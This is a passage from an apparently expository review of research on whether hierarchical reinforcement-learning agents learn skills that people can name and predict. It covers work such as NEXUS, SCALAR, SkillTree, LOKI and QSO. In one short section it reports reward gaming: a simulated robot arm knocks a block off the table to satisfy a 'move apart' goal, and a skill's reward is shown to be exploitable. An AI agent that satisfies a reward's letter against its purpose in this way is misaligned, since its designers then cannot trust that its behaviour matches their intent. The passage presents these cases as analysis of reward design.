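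Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength, the weight a method gives to separation, together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which determines a network's starting values, among other things. The same method and settings could separate the factors well in one run and poorly in the next, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. This suggests that the ties in the theorem matter in practice.

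The same reasoning applies to skills, because training on the task reward also depends only on the result of a hidden code. f is less constrained for an agent than in the theorem, since it doesn't have to preserve how often each code occurs.

The proof doesn't carry over to skills. It assumes that true factors produced the images, but there is no true list of skills for an agent to discover. The images are also separate and unordered, while an agent sees what follows from its own actions. Locatello and colleagues mention interaction and structure over time as promising ways around their result. Even a method that got around it might produce skills that nobody could describe, because people don't necessarily have a word for a factor that varies independently of the others.

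### What could break the ties

The best reply to the argument is that training doesn't pick at random from all the solutions with the same return. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point about the image theorem, which ignores any structure in real data. Some models may settle on the separate factors rather than a mixture of them. For skills, the way networks learn, their limited capacity, the variety of tasks or a limit on information might influence which solution training reaches. Each can favour some ways of dividing behaviour into skills over others, but whether it favours human concepts depends on further conditions.

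Neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. On the ten-state route, neighbouring camera images look much alike except at the doorway, where the view changes, so switching skills there may be easiest for the high-level policy. This produces meaningful skills in general only if people also group together the situations that the network responds to similarly. But a patch of sunlight on the kitchen floor might change the image more than the doorway does.

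Lachapelle proves that smoothness can fix the meaning of a code. His learner infers a code for each action from pairs of video frames. Suppose that each action's effect varies continuously with the state, that different actions always have different effects, and that the states in which an action occurs form one connected region. If the learner fits the videos perfectly, with continuous networks and no randomness in its codes, it must give each action the same code everywhere, because the code can't jump from 1 to 2 within a connected region. If the videos show left turns in two separate regions, "left" could have a different code in each. The proof also relies on a fixed set of real actions, which has no counterpart when an agent invents its own skills.

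Even strong assumptions can leave part of the code undetermined. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method whose reward has the same form as METRA's. It proves that if the skills are diverse enough, and several assumptions hold about how each skill changes the state, the network that encodes the agent's observations recovers the true features of the environment up to a linear map. For a robot in a maze, such a map could mix position with orientation, so that no single number stands for either. Training doesn't undo this mixture, though a person who knew the robot's true position could.

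Limited capacity works differently. Suppose the robot has to drive forward in eight of the ten states and turn left once in each room. If each skill is so simple that it can produce only one action, one skill must drive and the other must turn. This division makes sense to people, though it has nothing to do with rooms. With a more complex body, however, one small network might easily produce both half a step and a twist of the wrist. Limited capacity favours human concepts only if behaviour that is simple for the network to produce is also simple for people to describe. The limit has no effect if each skill's network is still large enough to solve the whole task.

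A wider variety of tasks can rule out some divisions. At the junction, a third task that always requires a left turn eliminates the skills that turn left 80% and 20% of the time, since neither can do it reliably. Schur proves a similar result for the videos. If the demonstrators behave differently enough, the learner can recover the hidden actions up to a change of names by choosing the solution in which the actions' effects are least spread out. The names could still differ from state to state, as in Lachapelle's example, unless the effects change continuously across a connected set of states and no two actions ever have the same effect.

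For skills that last many steps, variety helps only if the agent has a reason to reuse them. The two methods that scored 0.32 in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues had learned from recordings of many different tasks. The researchers' own method added a penalty for the length of the message needed to specify the skills in a recording:

average number of skills × H[z],

where H[z] is the entropy of the skill codes. If a recording has 30 steps and each of five equally common actions is its own skill, the message costs 30 × log 5, or about 48. If the recording consists of three skills, each for fetching one of ten equally common objects, it costs 3 × log 10, or about 6.9. With this penalty and the three-step minimum during training, the score rose to 0.92, and each skill moved to an object and picked it up.

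This is the best evidence that a general preference for simplicity can recover divisions that people would choose. It worked because the tasks had fetching an object in common. If the objects had always appeared in the same pairs, a skill that fetched two at once would have made the message shorter. Training on many tasks therefore favours human concepts when the tasks share parts that people name and something in the training encourages reusing them.

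A limit on information can have a similar effect, but the outcome depends on what else is learning. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a network to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a given order. They then froze the network and trained a controller to improve its predictions by steering its internal activity, with a penalty on the information in the controller's codes. The controller could change its code at any time and was not given the boundaries between subgoals, but its switches matched the changes of subgoal almost perfectly, both in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot.

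When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the network and the controller together with the same objective, this structure disappeared. For most settings of the penalty on information, the controller switched only once, at the start of the sequence. Presumably, a code chosen at the start can carry the whole plan if the network can learn to decode it. When the network was frozen, a little extra information at the right moments greatly improved the predictions, so switching at the subgoal boundaries was the best solution over a wide range of penalties. An information limit therefore favours human concepts only if the useful messages that need the least information are the ones a person would send. In this experiment, that depended on a network that had already learned about the subgoals and could no longer change. The experiment used imitation rather than a task reward, but it shows that an information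 limit that favours human concepts when one part is frozen can stop doing so when both parts are trained together.

The argument from reward shows that the task reward doesn't guarantee meaningful skills, but it doesn't show that a trained agent lacks them. Two assignments out of 1,024 are about 0.2% of the possible solutions, but that isn't the chance that training will find one of them. A network that switches most easily at doorways might find one nearly every time.

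## The view that meaning must be built in

If the task reward leaves the meaning of a skill open, the designer can define the skill with a reward of its own. Suppose code 3 of the fetching robot earns 1 when the robot reaches the doorway and 0 at every other step. A version of code 3 that stops halfway to the table then earns nothing, even if the robot delivers the cup just as quickly. The designer can also restrict when a skill may start, for example by allowing "grasp the cup" only when the cup is within reach.

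Emunds and colleagues argue that meaning must be built in, because skills an agent discovers by itself often overlap and the policy choosing among them remains opaque. If so, such an agent would learn the readable skills a designer needs only by chance.

### Skills with two-word names

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) gave an early agent of this kind 24 tasks in Minecraft, each with a two-word description. The first word was "find", "get", "put" or "stack", and the second was one of six colours. "Find blue" means walking up to a blue block, and "stack blue" means putting two blue blocks together.

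The agent learned the verbs in stages, in an order that people chose. It began with "find". At each later stage it gained a new high-level policy, which could call on every task the agent had already learned. This policy has three parts. A switch decides whether to use an old skill or a basic action such as turning left. An instruction policy chooses the two words that name the old skill, and a third part chooses the basic action. The agent therefore acts according to

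π_old(a|s,g′) if e = 0, or π_new(a|s,g) if e = 1,

where e is the output of the switch, g is the current task and g′ is the instruction to the old skills. A typical plan for "stack blue" is "get blue", "find blue", "put blue".

Shu and colleagues also counted how often each instruction followed another in successful episodes, and used the counts to adjust the agent's choice of the next instruction. Suppose the instruction policy splits its probability equally between two instructions, but in past successes one of them followed the previous instruction four times as often as the other. The agent then picks that one 80% of the time.

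The words keep their meaning because the agent first learned "find blue" from a reward for reaching a blue block, and later stages leave that skill unchanged. The new policy learns when to use it. Even training the three new parts together was unstable, so the researchers updated one part at a time, switching every 500 iterations.

In one test, the researchers trained "get" with a single block in the room and then added blocks of other colours. With the added blocks, a flat agent succeeded 29% of the time and the hierarchical agent 94%. A flat agent can ignore the colour and still succeed when there is only one block, whereas the hierarchical agent passes the colour on to "find", which already responds to it. In another test, they removed the wall between two rooms. Both agents had succeeded at "get" about 97% of the time in the small rooms, but in the large one the flat agent's success rate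 fell to 45% and the hierarchical agent's to 65%.

These tests measure whether the agent succeeds, not whether people understand it. As evidence of understanding, Shu and colleagues offer only examples of the agent's plans. In one plan, "find" appears twice in a row because the first call ended before the agent had completed the task. Someone who knew only the skill's name would have expected the first call to end with the agent at the block.

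### NEXUS and its skill rewards

NEXUS, a game-playing system by Emunds and colleagues, receives a list of objects and their properties instead of the screen's pixels. In Seaquest, the list includes the submarine, sharks, divers and oxygen level. A designer can easily write a rule or reward about a diver on this list, but would struggle to write one about a diver's pixels.

GPT-4o drafted the skills and their rewards from the game's manual and the format of the object list. After editing its answer, the researchers had three skills for Seaquest:

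- "fight enemies" earns 1 when the score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life;
- "rescue divers" earns a reward when the number of divers on board rises;
- "surface" earns 0.1 when the oxygen refills.

Each skill n has its own network, Qₙ(s,a), which estimates how much of that skill's reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s. The skill normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate towards the target

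Rₙ(t) = rₙ(t) + γ[λRₙ(t+1) + (1 − λ) maxₐ Qₙ(sₜ₊₁,a)],

where rₙ(t) is the skill's reward at step t. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target relies on the rewards that followed in the recording and how far on the network's own forecast. Suppose "surface" earns nothing at this step, its target for the next step is 0.10 and its forecast for the next step is 0.06. With λ at 0.65 and γ at 0.99, the new target is 0.99 × (0.65 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.06), or about 0.085.

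A learned high-level policy has a network Q(s,n), which estimates the game's own return if the agent chooses skill n. Its target has the same form:

R(t) = r(t) + γ[λR(t+1) + (1 − λ) maxₙ Q(sₜ₊₁,n)].

Here r is the game's reward, which appears in a skill's formula only if the designer put it there, as with the score in "fight enemies".

NEXUS has no separate termination rule, because the high-level policy chooses a skill again at every step. Emunds and colleagues built three versions of this policy. The neural version picks the skill with the highest Q(s,n), and the rule-based version follows a fixed set of rules. In the mixed version, rules determine which skills the agent may use at each step, and the network picks the one with the highest Q(s,n) among them.

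### Reading the Seaquest rules

The fixed rules for Seaquest fit in four lines:

1. If oxygen is below 10 or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is within 40 pixels, fight enemies.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight enemies.

Suppose the submarine has plenty of oxygen and two divers on board, with a shark 30 pixels away and another diver available. The second rule applies, so the submarine fights. Once the shark is dead or more than 40 pixels away, the third rule applies and the submarine goes for the diver. If the oxygen then drops to 9, it heads for the surface, even with another shark beside it. A reader can predict when each skill starts and stops, which is half of what makes a skill meaningful. But the reader can't tell from the rules how the submarine will get past the shark on its way up.

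In the mixed version, fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. These rules are much weaker guides to behaviour, since the agent used its rescue skill in only about 30% of the steps when it was allowed and its surfacing skill in about 70%. A person who knows the rules can rule out some skills but often can't tell which of the others will run. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the agent's learned choice with a random choice among the allowed skills, the score dropped noticeably in both Seaquest and Kangaroo, the other Atari game in their main tests.

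The comparison between NEXUS and NUDGE, an earlier agent that applies logic rules directly to actions, uses three measures of how hard the rules are to follow: the number of rules, the number of conditions and the average number of checks per decision. For Seaquest, NUDGE needs 16 rules with 46 conditions and averages 23.56 checks. The fixed version of NEXUS needs four rules with four conditions. Its rules can end in four ways, after 1, 3, 4 or 4 checks, for an average of 3. The mixed version of NEXUS has two rules, three conditions and an average of 2.5 checks.

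Much of this reduction comes from the rules in NEXUS choosing only a skill and leaving the action to a neural network, while NUDGE's rules lead all the way to an action such as firing left. The averages also treat every outcome as equally common. By this measure, the mixed version is the simplest of the three, although a network that nobody can read makes its final choice. The counts show that the rules are short and therefore easy to check, but they are weak evidence of how well a person could predict the agent.

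### Separate rewards under joint training

Besides Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues used Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her child, and Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft. They compared NEXUS with PQN, a flat agent that learns in a similar way, and on the Atari games with PPO, another standard flat agent. They also compared it with HPQN, a hierarchical agent trained on the game's reward alone. They trained every agent with six random seeds.

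They then measured how much of each skill's reward the agents collected. The baselines concentrated on whatever earned the most reward in the game, which was shooting in Seaquest and dealing with threats in Kangaroo. The NEXUS agents learned most of the intended skills, and learned them more evenly. In Crafter they learned all five, while PQN learned only some.

HPQN and the neural version of NEXUS both train their two levels at the same time, and neither has rules. The main difference is that each skill in NEXUS has its own reward. Joint training alone therefore does not explain why HPQN failed to acquire the intended skills, and the lack of separate skill rewards looks more important. In NEXUS, a change in the high-level policy alters which situations a skill learns from, but the skill's reward stays the same. HPQN has no comparable constraint on its skills while the high-level policy changes.

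This comparison is limited because the researchers scored HPQN on rewards it never received, so it could hardly have matched the agents trained on them. Its low scores show that the game's reward didn't lead to the skills the designers wanted, but the skills it did learn might still have had some other short description.

Another experiment tested whether the extra rewards would have helped without separate skills. The researchers trained three versions of PQN, each on a single signal that combined the skill rewards. One version used the rules to switch between the rewards, another weighted them equally, and the third used weights from a language model. All three learned some individual skills, such as surfacing, but failed to coordinate them and scored far below NEXUS. Evidently the separation of skills mattered, not just the extra information in the rewards.

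The table gives average results for the two Atari games. It includes NUDGE and BlendRL. BlendRL combines hand-written rules about actions with a neural policy. The share of the Kangaroo level is based on how many platforms the agent reached, and a figure above 100% presumably means the agent went on to the next level.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Seaquest score without enemies | Kangaroo score | Share of Kangaroo level |
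|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 102% |

NEXUS, which uses named skills, performed no worse than the flat neural agents. In Kangaroo, the versions with rules scored about the same as PQN but climbed much further, because they spent less time collecting easy points. Some average scores come from runs that varied widely, though. The neural version's Kangaroo score has a standard deviation of 1,771, almost as large as the average.

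The column without enemies shows what the rules add. Emunds and colleagues trained the agents on the normal game and then removed the sharks and enemy submarines, which should make the game easier. The neural version scored 0, as did PQN, although its skills had the same rewards as the other two versions' skills. Meaningful skills are of little use if the high-level policy calls them at the wrong times, and a neural high-level policy can learn behavior that fails when the game changes.

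### Fixing a vocabulary

A designer can supply a few basic concepts and define skills in terms of them, instead of writing a reward for every skill. In *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) did this for a simulated robot arm, choosing the relations "close", "above", "in bin" and "holding". With two blocks on the table, the state becomes a list of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the red block is above the green one. A goal is another such list, and the low-level policy gets a reward when the state matches it.

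The high-level policy is a symbolic planner, a program that searches for steps that lead from the current list to the desired one. A person can read the plan before the robot moves, and add or reorder steps. The agent succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts on each of eight tasks, such as swapping two stacked blocks or clearing a desk. A flat agent with the same goals succeeded in 80% of attempts on one task and at most 30% on each of the others. However, each skill runs for a fixed number of steps, so a reader can learn from its name what should be true when it finishes, but not when that will be.

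A planner also has to know what each skill requires and changes, which people wrote by hand in earlier systems. Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, had the agent learn this from experience as logic rules, though an expert still supplied the objects and relations. Each skill has one relation as its subgoal, receives a bonus when that relation becomes true, and stops only then. Xu and Fekri report that the agent needed 30% to 40% less experience than earlier methods. Readers benefit because they can inspect the learned rules as well as the plan.

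A language model can take over part of this work. In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one to propose skills for Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. For each skill, the model writes what the agent must have beforehand, what it will gain and use up, and a reward function. A planner then puts the skills in order. To make a stone pickaxe, the agent collects wood, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe and mines stone.

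SCALAR keeps updating the earlier skills while it trains a new one, because otherwise they get worse. An earlier skill also receives credit for rewards that come later in the plan. As a result, "collect iron" learns not to rush to the ore when that would leave the player weak and next to a monster, but it still ends when the iron is in the inventory. This is further evidence that training skills together need not destroy their meaning, as long as each skill has a fixed goal.

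Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order. Their agent explores until one of a set of yes-or-no facts changes, turns that change into an option, and then asks a language model to name it. If "has coffee" becomes false and "delivered coffee" becomes true, the name is "act(coffee, office)". When a later option gets the same name, the agent reuses the old skill.

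This saved the agent from relearning how to fetch coffee in a new task. But people had chosen the facts, and the prompt allowed only a handful of names. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the options for going from the right ladder to the middle one with and without the key got the same name. The shared name is convenient here because the route is the same, but it would have hidden the difference if the key had changed what the agent should do on the way.

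Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, relied least on human concepts. When their agent reaches a highly novel state, it looks for the few features that make the state novel. In the simpler games, it replaces one feature at a time with its value from a more familiar state and checks how far the novelty drops. It then creates an option whose subgoal depends only on the features that mattered. The agent discovers subgoals and trains the options for them in the same training run. In three games, with five seeds each, it earned more reward than both flat agents and a version whose subgoals had to match the whole image.

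One of these subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge was for the player to appear in a certain part of the screen, whatever the room, score or number of lives. Another was to pick up the key with exactly one life left. Both have short descriptions, but a person wouldn't think of the second as a goal. Other subgoals depended on enemies that the agent couldn't control. Limiting a subgoal to a few features keeps its description short but doesn't guarantee that the features make sense together to a person.

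### Wrong and missing concepts

Designers and language models can both be mistaken about what a task needs. The model in SCALAR first estimated that the agent would need 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron to collect a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 are enough. Zabounidis and colleagues let the model correct such errors by comparing its estimates with recordings of the agent's first successes. Without this step, the success rate fell from 88% to 67% for collecting a diamond, and from 91% to 0% for growing and eating a plant. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the game's manual doesn't mention that the player has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime.

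The mistaken plan for the diamond was still readable, and anyone who read it would have correctly expected the agent to gather too much wood. So a wrong concept may make an agent perform worse while leaving it predictable. The wrong concept becomes a problem for readers when the environment changes after training. When the researchers doubled the iron needed for an iron pickaxe, the agent's success rate without corrections fell to 5%, and the plan no longer described what the agent could achieve. With corrections, the success rate was 86%.

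A missing skill is harder to notice than a wrong number. SCALAR entered Craftax's dungeon in only 58% of attempts, while the best flat agent did so in about 97%. The flat agents received rewards for all kinds of achievements and learned to fight along the way. A player can reach the dungeon without fighting, so SCALAR's list of skills left out combat. The list did help further on, where a separate skill for killing eight orcs took the agent into the Gnomish Mines in 9% of attempts, while no flat agent got there.

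### Rewards that miss their purpose

A reward can also fail to match the name of its skill. GPT-4o's draft for Seaquest calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number of divers in the object list. An empty submarine with no divers around it would have counted as full, and the draft's rules would have sent it to the surface. Emunds and colleagues replaced this with the game's own counter. They list many other changes, including new thresholds and a different order of priorities. For Crafter, they wrote all the skill rewards themselves. The language model saved them some work, but people still had to decide what the skills would mean.

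Even the final rewards leave some room for unintended behaviour. The "Fight enemies" skill is rewarded for any rise in the score, and in Seaquest the score also rises when the submarine brings a full load of divers to the surface, so the skill could learn to deliver divers as well. In a more extreme case, the flat agent in the robot-arm experiment had to move two blocks apart and learned to knock one of them off the table. As Prakash and colleagues note, this isn't desirable behaviour, but the blocks were no longer close to each other.

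This is a particular risk because the skills remain neural networks. A reader can learn from the reward what a skill learned to pursue, but not how it will act or whether it will succeed in an unfamiliar situation. Emunds and colleagues accept this, and limit their claim to why the agent selects a skill and what the skill's training rewarded. By the standard of a meaningful skill, that leaves part of the behaviour unexplained. A reader can predict where the submarine will end up after "surface" if all goes well, but can predict much less about "fight enemies", which has no natural end point.

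### Objects and readers

All these methods need some way to recognise the concepts in what the agent observes. NEXUS, SCALAR and the robot arm received them directly from the simulator. Bagaria and colleagues worked from images, but used existing image-processing tools to pick out the objects. A home robot would have to recognise a cup or a doorway through its camera, and would sometimes make mistakes.

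Emunds and colleagues simulated such errors by shifting objects' positions by a few pixels and by having the agent miss 10% of detections, in which case it kept the object's last known position. When the errors appeared only after training, all the agents did much worse in Seaquest, though the versions with rules still rescued a fair number of divers. When the errors were also present during training, NEXUS did only slightly worse. In Kangaroo, most agents did about as well as before or better. This suggests agents can cope with a moderate number of errors if they learn with them. The result doesn't cover objects that the detector has no category for, which no rule or reward could mention.

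Emunds and colleagues also left a study with people for later, as did Prakash and colleagues. The closest experiment is in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* by Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), who had a language model write one reward for choosing skills and another for executing them. They proved that some instructions need this separation. For example, a rescue robot might have to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. If it is back at the drop-off point and both food and medicine remain to be collected, what it should fetch next depends on what it just delivered. A flat reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't consistently favor the right choice unless the state records the last delivery, whereas a reward for the high-level policy can also depend on the previous skill.

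Thirty outside participants with no stake in the method watched videos of the agents and rated how well the behaviour matched the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. For keeping to one type of supply, agents with separate rewards averaged 4.76 and agents with a flat reward averaged 2.42. In a cooking task with a set order for chopping vegetables, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The participants also caught failures that task success would have missed. Of the policies with separate rewards that completed the rescue task, only 54% received full marks for overall behaviour from everyone who rated them.

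But the participants in the study by Qian and colleagues judged behaviour they had already seen rather than predicting it from the instructions, and many different routes through the rescue area would have earned a 5. A comparable test of NEXUS would pause a game of Seaquest, show people the four rules, and ask them which skill will run next and where the submarine will be when it stops. Careful readers could answer the first question from the rules, but the answer to the second depends on what the networks have learned.

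## The view that meaning can be read out after training

People can study a skill that has no name. If nobody knows what code 3 means, an engineer can put the fetching robot in twenty different places, hold the code at 3, film what happens and write a description. On this view, designers don't have to choose the skills in advance or give each one its own reward.

If people name skills after training, the agent is not limited to concepts that someone thought of beforehand. It might have learned combat, for example, which SCALAR's list left out, and an observer could have named the skill later. But a skill may have no good name, because its code can mean different things in different rooms. An observer therefore needs few enough codes to study and a way to check whether a description is right.

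### Sixteen codes and a decision tree

Nobody can try out every vector in a continuous space of codes. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains an agent with only 8 or 16 codes and a high-level policy that people can read.

They cut recordings of a simulated robot arm doing various tasks into segments of equal length. An encoder turns each segment into a vector, and the method replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a small table of vectors, the codebook. A decoder learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the current state and the chosen entry. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together, so that each entry comes to represent a common kind of movement. The decoder becomes the low-level policy. Another model, the skill prior, learns to predict each segment's entry from the segment's first state.

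Next, the researchers froze the low-level policy and the prior, and trained the high-level policy by reinforcement learning. It maximises the return minus a penalty for choosing codes that the prior considers unlikely. The policy is a "soft" decision tree, which goes left at each node with probability

σ(w·x + b),

where x is the state, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts any number into a probability. If w·x + b is 2, the tree goes left 88% of the time. This form is easy to train but hard to read. In the kitchen task, the state consists of 60 numbers and the tree has 63 branching nodes, which makes 3,780 weights.

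Finally, they ran the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded which code it chose in each state, and fitted an ordinary decision tree to these choices. Each node of the new tree compares a single number, such as the position of the kettle, with a threshold. In the best version, they discarded the less successful episodes before fitting the tree.

The kitchen task was to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, in that order. The final tree had 64 leaves and completed 3.25 of the four subtasks on average, compared with 3.08 for a neural high-level policy with continuous codes. An ordinary decision tree that imitated this neural agent without the table of skills had 987 leaves and completed 2.11. Wen and colleagues' tree did slightly worse than the neural policy on a harder set of kitchen subtasks, with 2.62 against 2.82, but did better in two other environments.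 A tree with three levels, which has at most eight leaves, completed 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen task.

The agent can run on the final tree, so a reader sees the rule that selects the skills. Many other readable trees only imitate an agent that keeps running on its original network. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of such trees in a simulated rescue mission ranged from 83% to 100%, depending on the agent and its behaviour, so the least accurate tree would mislead a reader about one decision in six.

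But each leaf contains only the number of a code, much as the short rules in NEXUS end in a skill and leave the action to a network. To learn what the codes do, Wen and colleagues held each of the 16 fixed in turn and measured how often the arm completed each subtask. Different codes favoured different subtasks, but some were not specific to one. In a successful episode, the agent chose the same code many times in a row while it worked on a subtask. A reader therefore knows that control returns to the tree after a fixed number of steps, but has to work out from the tree when the arm will move on to another subtask.

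The researchers acknowledge that the low-level policy remains opaque. They also kept adjusting the codebook while the high-level policy learned, so a name that fitted a code after the first stage might not fit by the end.

SkillTree learns its skills from recordings and freezes its low-level policy, so it does not show that a jointly trained agent would be as easy to read. One could try the same approach on such an agent by sorting its code vectors into 16 groups and fitting a tree to the groups. This would work only if the low-level policy behaves similarly for all the vectors in a group.

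### Skills from recordings

*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* starts from recordings with no codes. Its method, LOKI, used 71 successful recordings from the same kitchen environment, covering three tasks with four subtasks each. Each recording had a task label but no marked boundaries between subtasks.

LOKI first looks for the parts of a recording that are specific to one task. An encoder turns every step into a vector z, and the distances from z to the codebook entries e become probabilities,

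p(k) = exp(−‖z − eₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − eⱼ‖²).

Training associates the entries with the tasks. When the arm does something that occurs in only one task, such as moving the kettle, z lies close to one entry. If the squared distances to three entries are 0.1, 4 and 4, the entropy of p is about 0.19. When the arm opens the microwave, which all three tasks require, z is about equally far from all the entries and the entropy approaches log 3, about 1.10. A sudden change in entropy marks a boundary.

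A second model then learns to reconstruct short stretches of each recording. Its error jumps when the arm starts doing something new, which suggests further boundaries. LOKI groups the resulting segments by similarity and merges neighbours that fall into the same group. Lastly, it finds the most typical sequence of skills for each task and makes every recording of the task follow it, even if this means adding a boundary the earlier steps missed.

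LOKI uses these segments to train a low-level policy by imitation and a termination rule that detects the last state of a skill. The high-level policy is the fixed sequence of skills for the task. The termination rule was 93.7% accurate, allowing for an error of four steps either way. This is encouraging, because a meaningful skill needs a predictable end, but a rule that never ended a skill could also be highly accurate, since most states are not the end of one.

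The skills lined up well with the kitchen's known subtasks. Opening the microwave and opening a hinged cabinet, which both involve swinging a door, had similar vectors. This readability came with less accurate predictions. On new recordings, LOKI's two versions had average prediction errors of 6.9 and 7.8, compared with 2.1 for a flat policy that knew only the task. Two other methods that use skills had larger errors, of 10.6 and 12.9.

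Part of the regularity comes from LOKI itself, which requires all recordings of a task to share one sequence. Applying LOKI to a trained hierarchical agent also poses a problem. Suppose the fetching robot crosses the kitchen under code 3 in the morning and alternates between codes 3 and 5 on the same route at night. LOKI might well extract the skill "cross the kitchen" from both recordings. That would describe the behaviour well, but it would not show what code 3 means or which code to block.

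### Do similar behaviours get similar codes?

With continuous codes, an engineer can try only a sample of them and has to assume that nearby codes produce similar behaviour. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related property, whether similar behaviours receive similar codes.

Their agent, QSO, learns from recordings. An encoder computes the code from the state at the start of a segment and the state a fixed number of steps later, so the code represents what changed rather than the exact movements. Two value networks shape the encoder. The low-level one estimates how good each action is for reaching the later state, which pushes apart codes that call for different actions. The high-level one estimates how much the segment helps with the overall goal, which puts little pressure on the encoder to distinguish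 segments that serve the same purpose. Moving two metres down a corridor can then have a similar code wherever the robot is, whereas a code that was simply the target position would be different in every corridor.

The researchers picked out groups of similar behaviours in a maze with a four-legged robot and in two tasks with a robot arm and cubes. They compared distances between codes within and across groups, relative to the typical distance between two random segments. QSO's codes were close together within groups and further apart across them. One earlier method, HIQL, gave similar codes to different groups. Another, OPAL, gave different codes to behaviours in the same group, as did using target positions.

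QSO did worse when either of its two value networks was kept from influencing the encoder. Success in the maze fell from 68% to 38% without the high-level network's influence, and success with two cubes fell from 70% to 47% without the low-level network's. Over all 11 environments, QSO succeeded in 54% of attempts and the next best method in 49%, so the more orderly codes did not make it perform worse than the other methods.

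The researchers chose the groups, so the test covers only similarities they had thought of. The codes are also harder to watch than they look in the plots, because the high-level policy outputs a new one at every step. The code drifts without clear switching times, and successive codes are about 30% as far apart as two random ones in the maze and 25% with two cubes. When the researchers made the agent keep each code for 13 steps, success fell from 68% to 54% in the maze and from 70% to 14% with the cubes. They conclude that a code carries a lot of information about the next action. A film of the arm under one fixed code would therefore be a poor guide to what that code does in normal use.

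### Testing a label

An engineer who has watched code 3 and labelled it "go to the nearest doorway and stop" still needs to test the label on runs they have not seen.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) provides a template for such a test. Participants saw a summary of an agent's policy and predicted its actions in states the summary left out, with a bonus for good predictions. In one environment, the experimenters avoided states in which several actions were equally good, since a wrong answer there might not reflect a misunderstanding.

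A label's success rate under one code should be compared with its rate under other codes, because a label can look accurate when it only describes what the robot usually does. If the robot stops at the nearest doorway in 17 of 20 new runs under code 3 and in 16 of 20 under code 5, the label describes its usual behaviour in that flat, and we learn little about code 3 from it.

The engineer has to force the skill instead of waiting for the high-level policy to choose it. Suppose the high-level policy chooses code 3 only when the robot is holding the cup, and the robot then always carries the cup to the doorway. The low-level policy may do this whenever there is a cup in the gripper, regardless of the code. To find out, the engineer can put the robot in the same state twice, once with code 3 and once with code 5. If the robot does the same thing both times, the code makes no difference in that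 state. The robot may behave strangely when a skill is forced in states where it never used that skill during training. A failure in those states limits where the label applies, but does not make it wrong elsewhere.

The engineer should also look at the results for each situation separately. Suppose code 3 takes the robot to the doorway in 19 of 20 runs from the kitchen, but in only 1 of 20 from the living room, where it usually releases the cup. The code stands for two fairly reliable skills, one for each room, but if the runs are pooled, it looks like one unreliable skill that reaches the doorway half the time. A label can cover both skills if it mentions the room, but with ten rooms and a different behaviour in each, it would be too long to be useful.

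Wen and colleagues ran a test of this kind with fixed codes, but they measured only which subtasks the arm completed. Wibault and colleagues examined where recorded behaviours fall in the space of codes. Neither group wrote down a label and then checked it on new runs.

### Is a flat agent any harder to read?

A sceptic could say that unnamed skills leave a hierarchical agent as opaque as a flat one. The high-level policy outputs only an index into another network, and knowing that the index is 3 may be no more useful than knowing the value of one unit in a flat network.

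This goes too far if the skills last for a while and the low-level policy responds to them. In Wen and colleagues' kitchen environment, an episode lasts 280 steps with nine motor values each, or 2,520 numbers. If each skill lasted ten steps, the high-level policy would produce only 28 numbers, each between 1 and 16. An observer can list them, see when they change, and run each skill again. A flat agent has no such list. The advantage disappears if the skills collapse, because an observer can learn nothing from a code that never changes or has no effect on the low-level policy. It also shrinks if the code changes at every step, as in QSO.

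The sceptic's comparison also wrongly assumes that all flat agents are unreadable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a flat agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a separate planning step.

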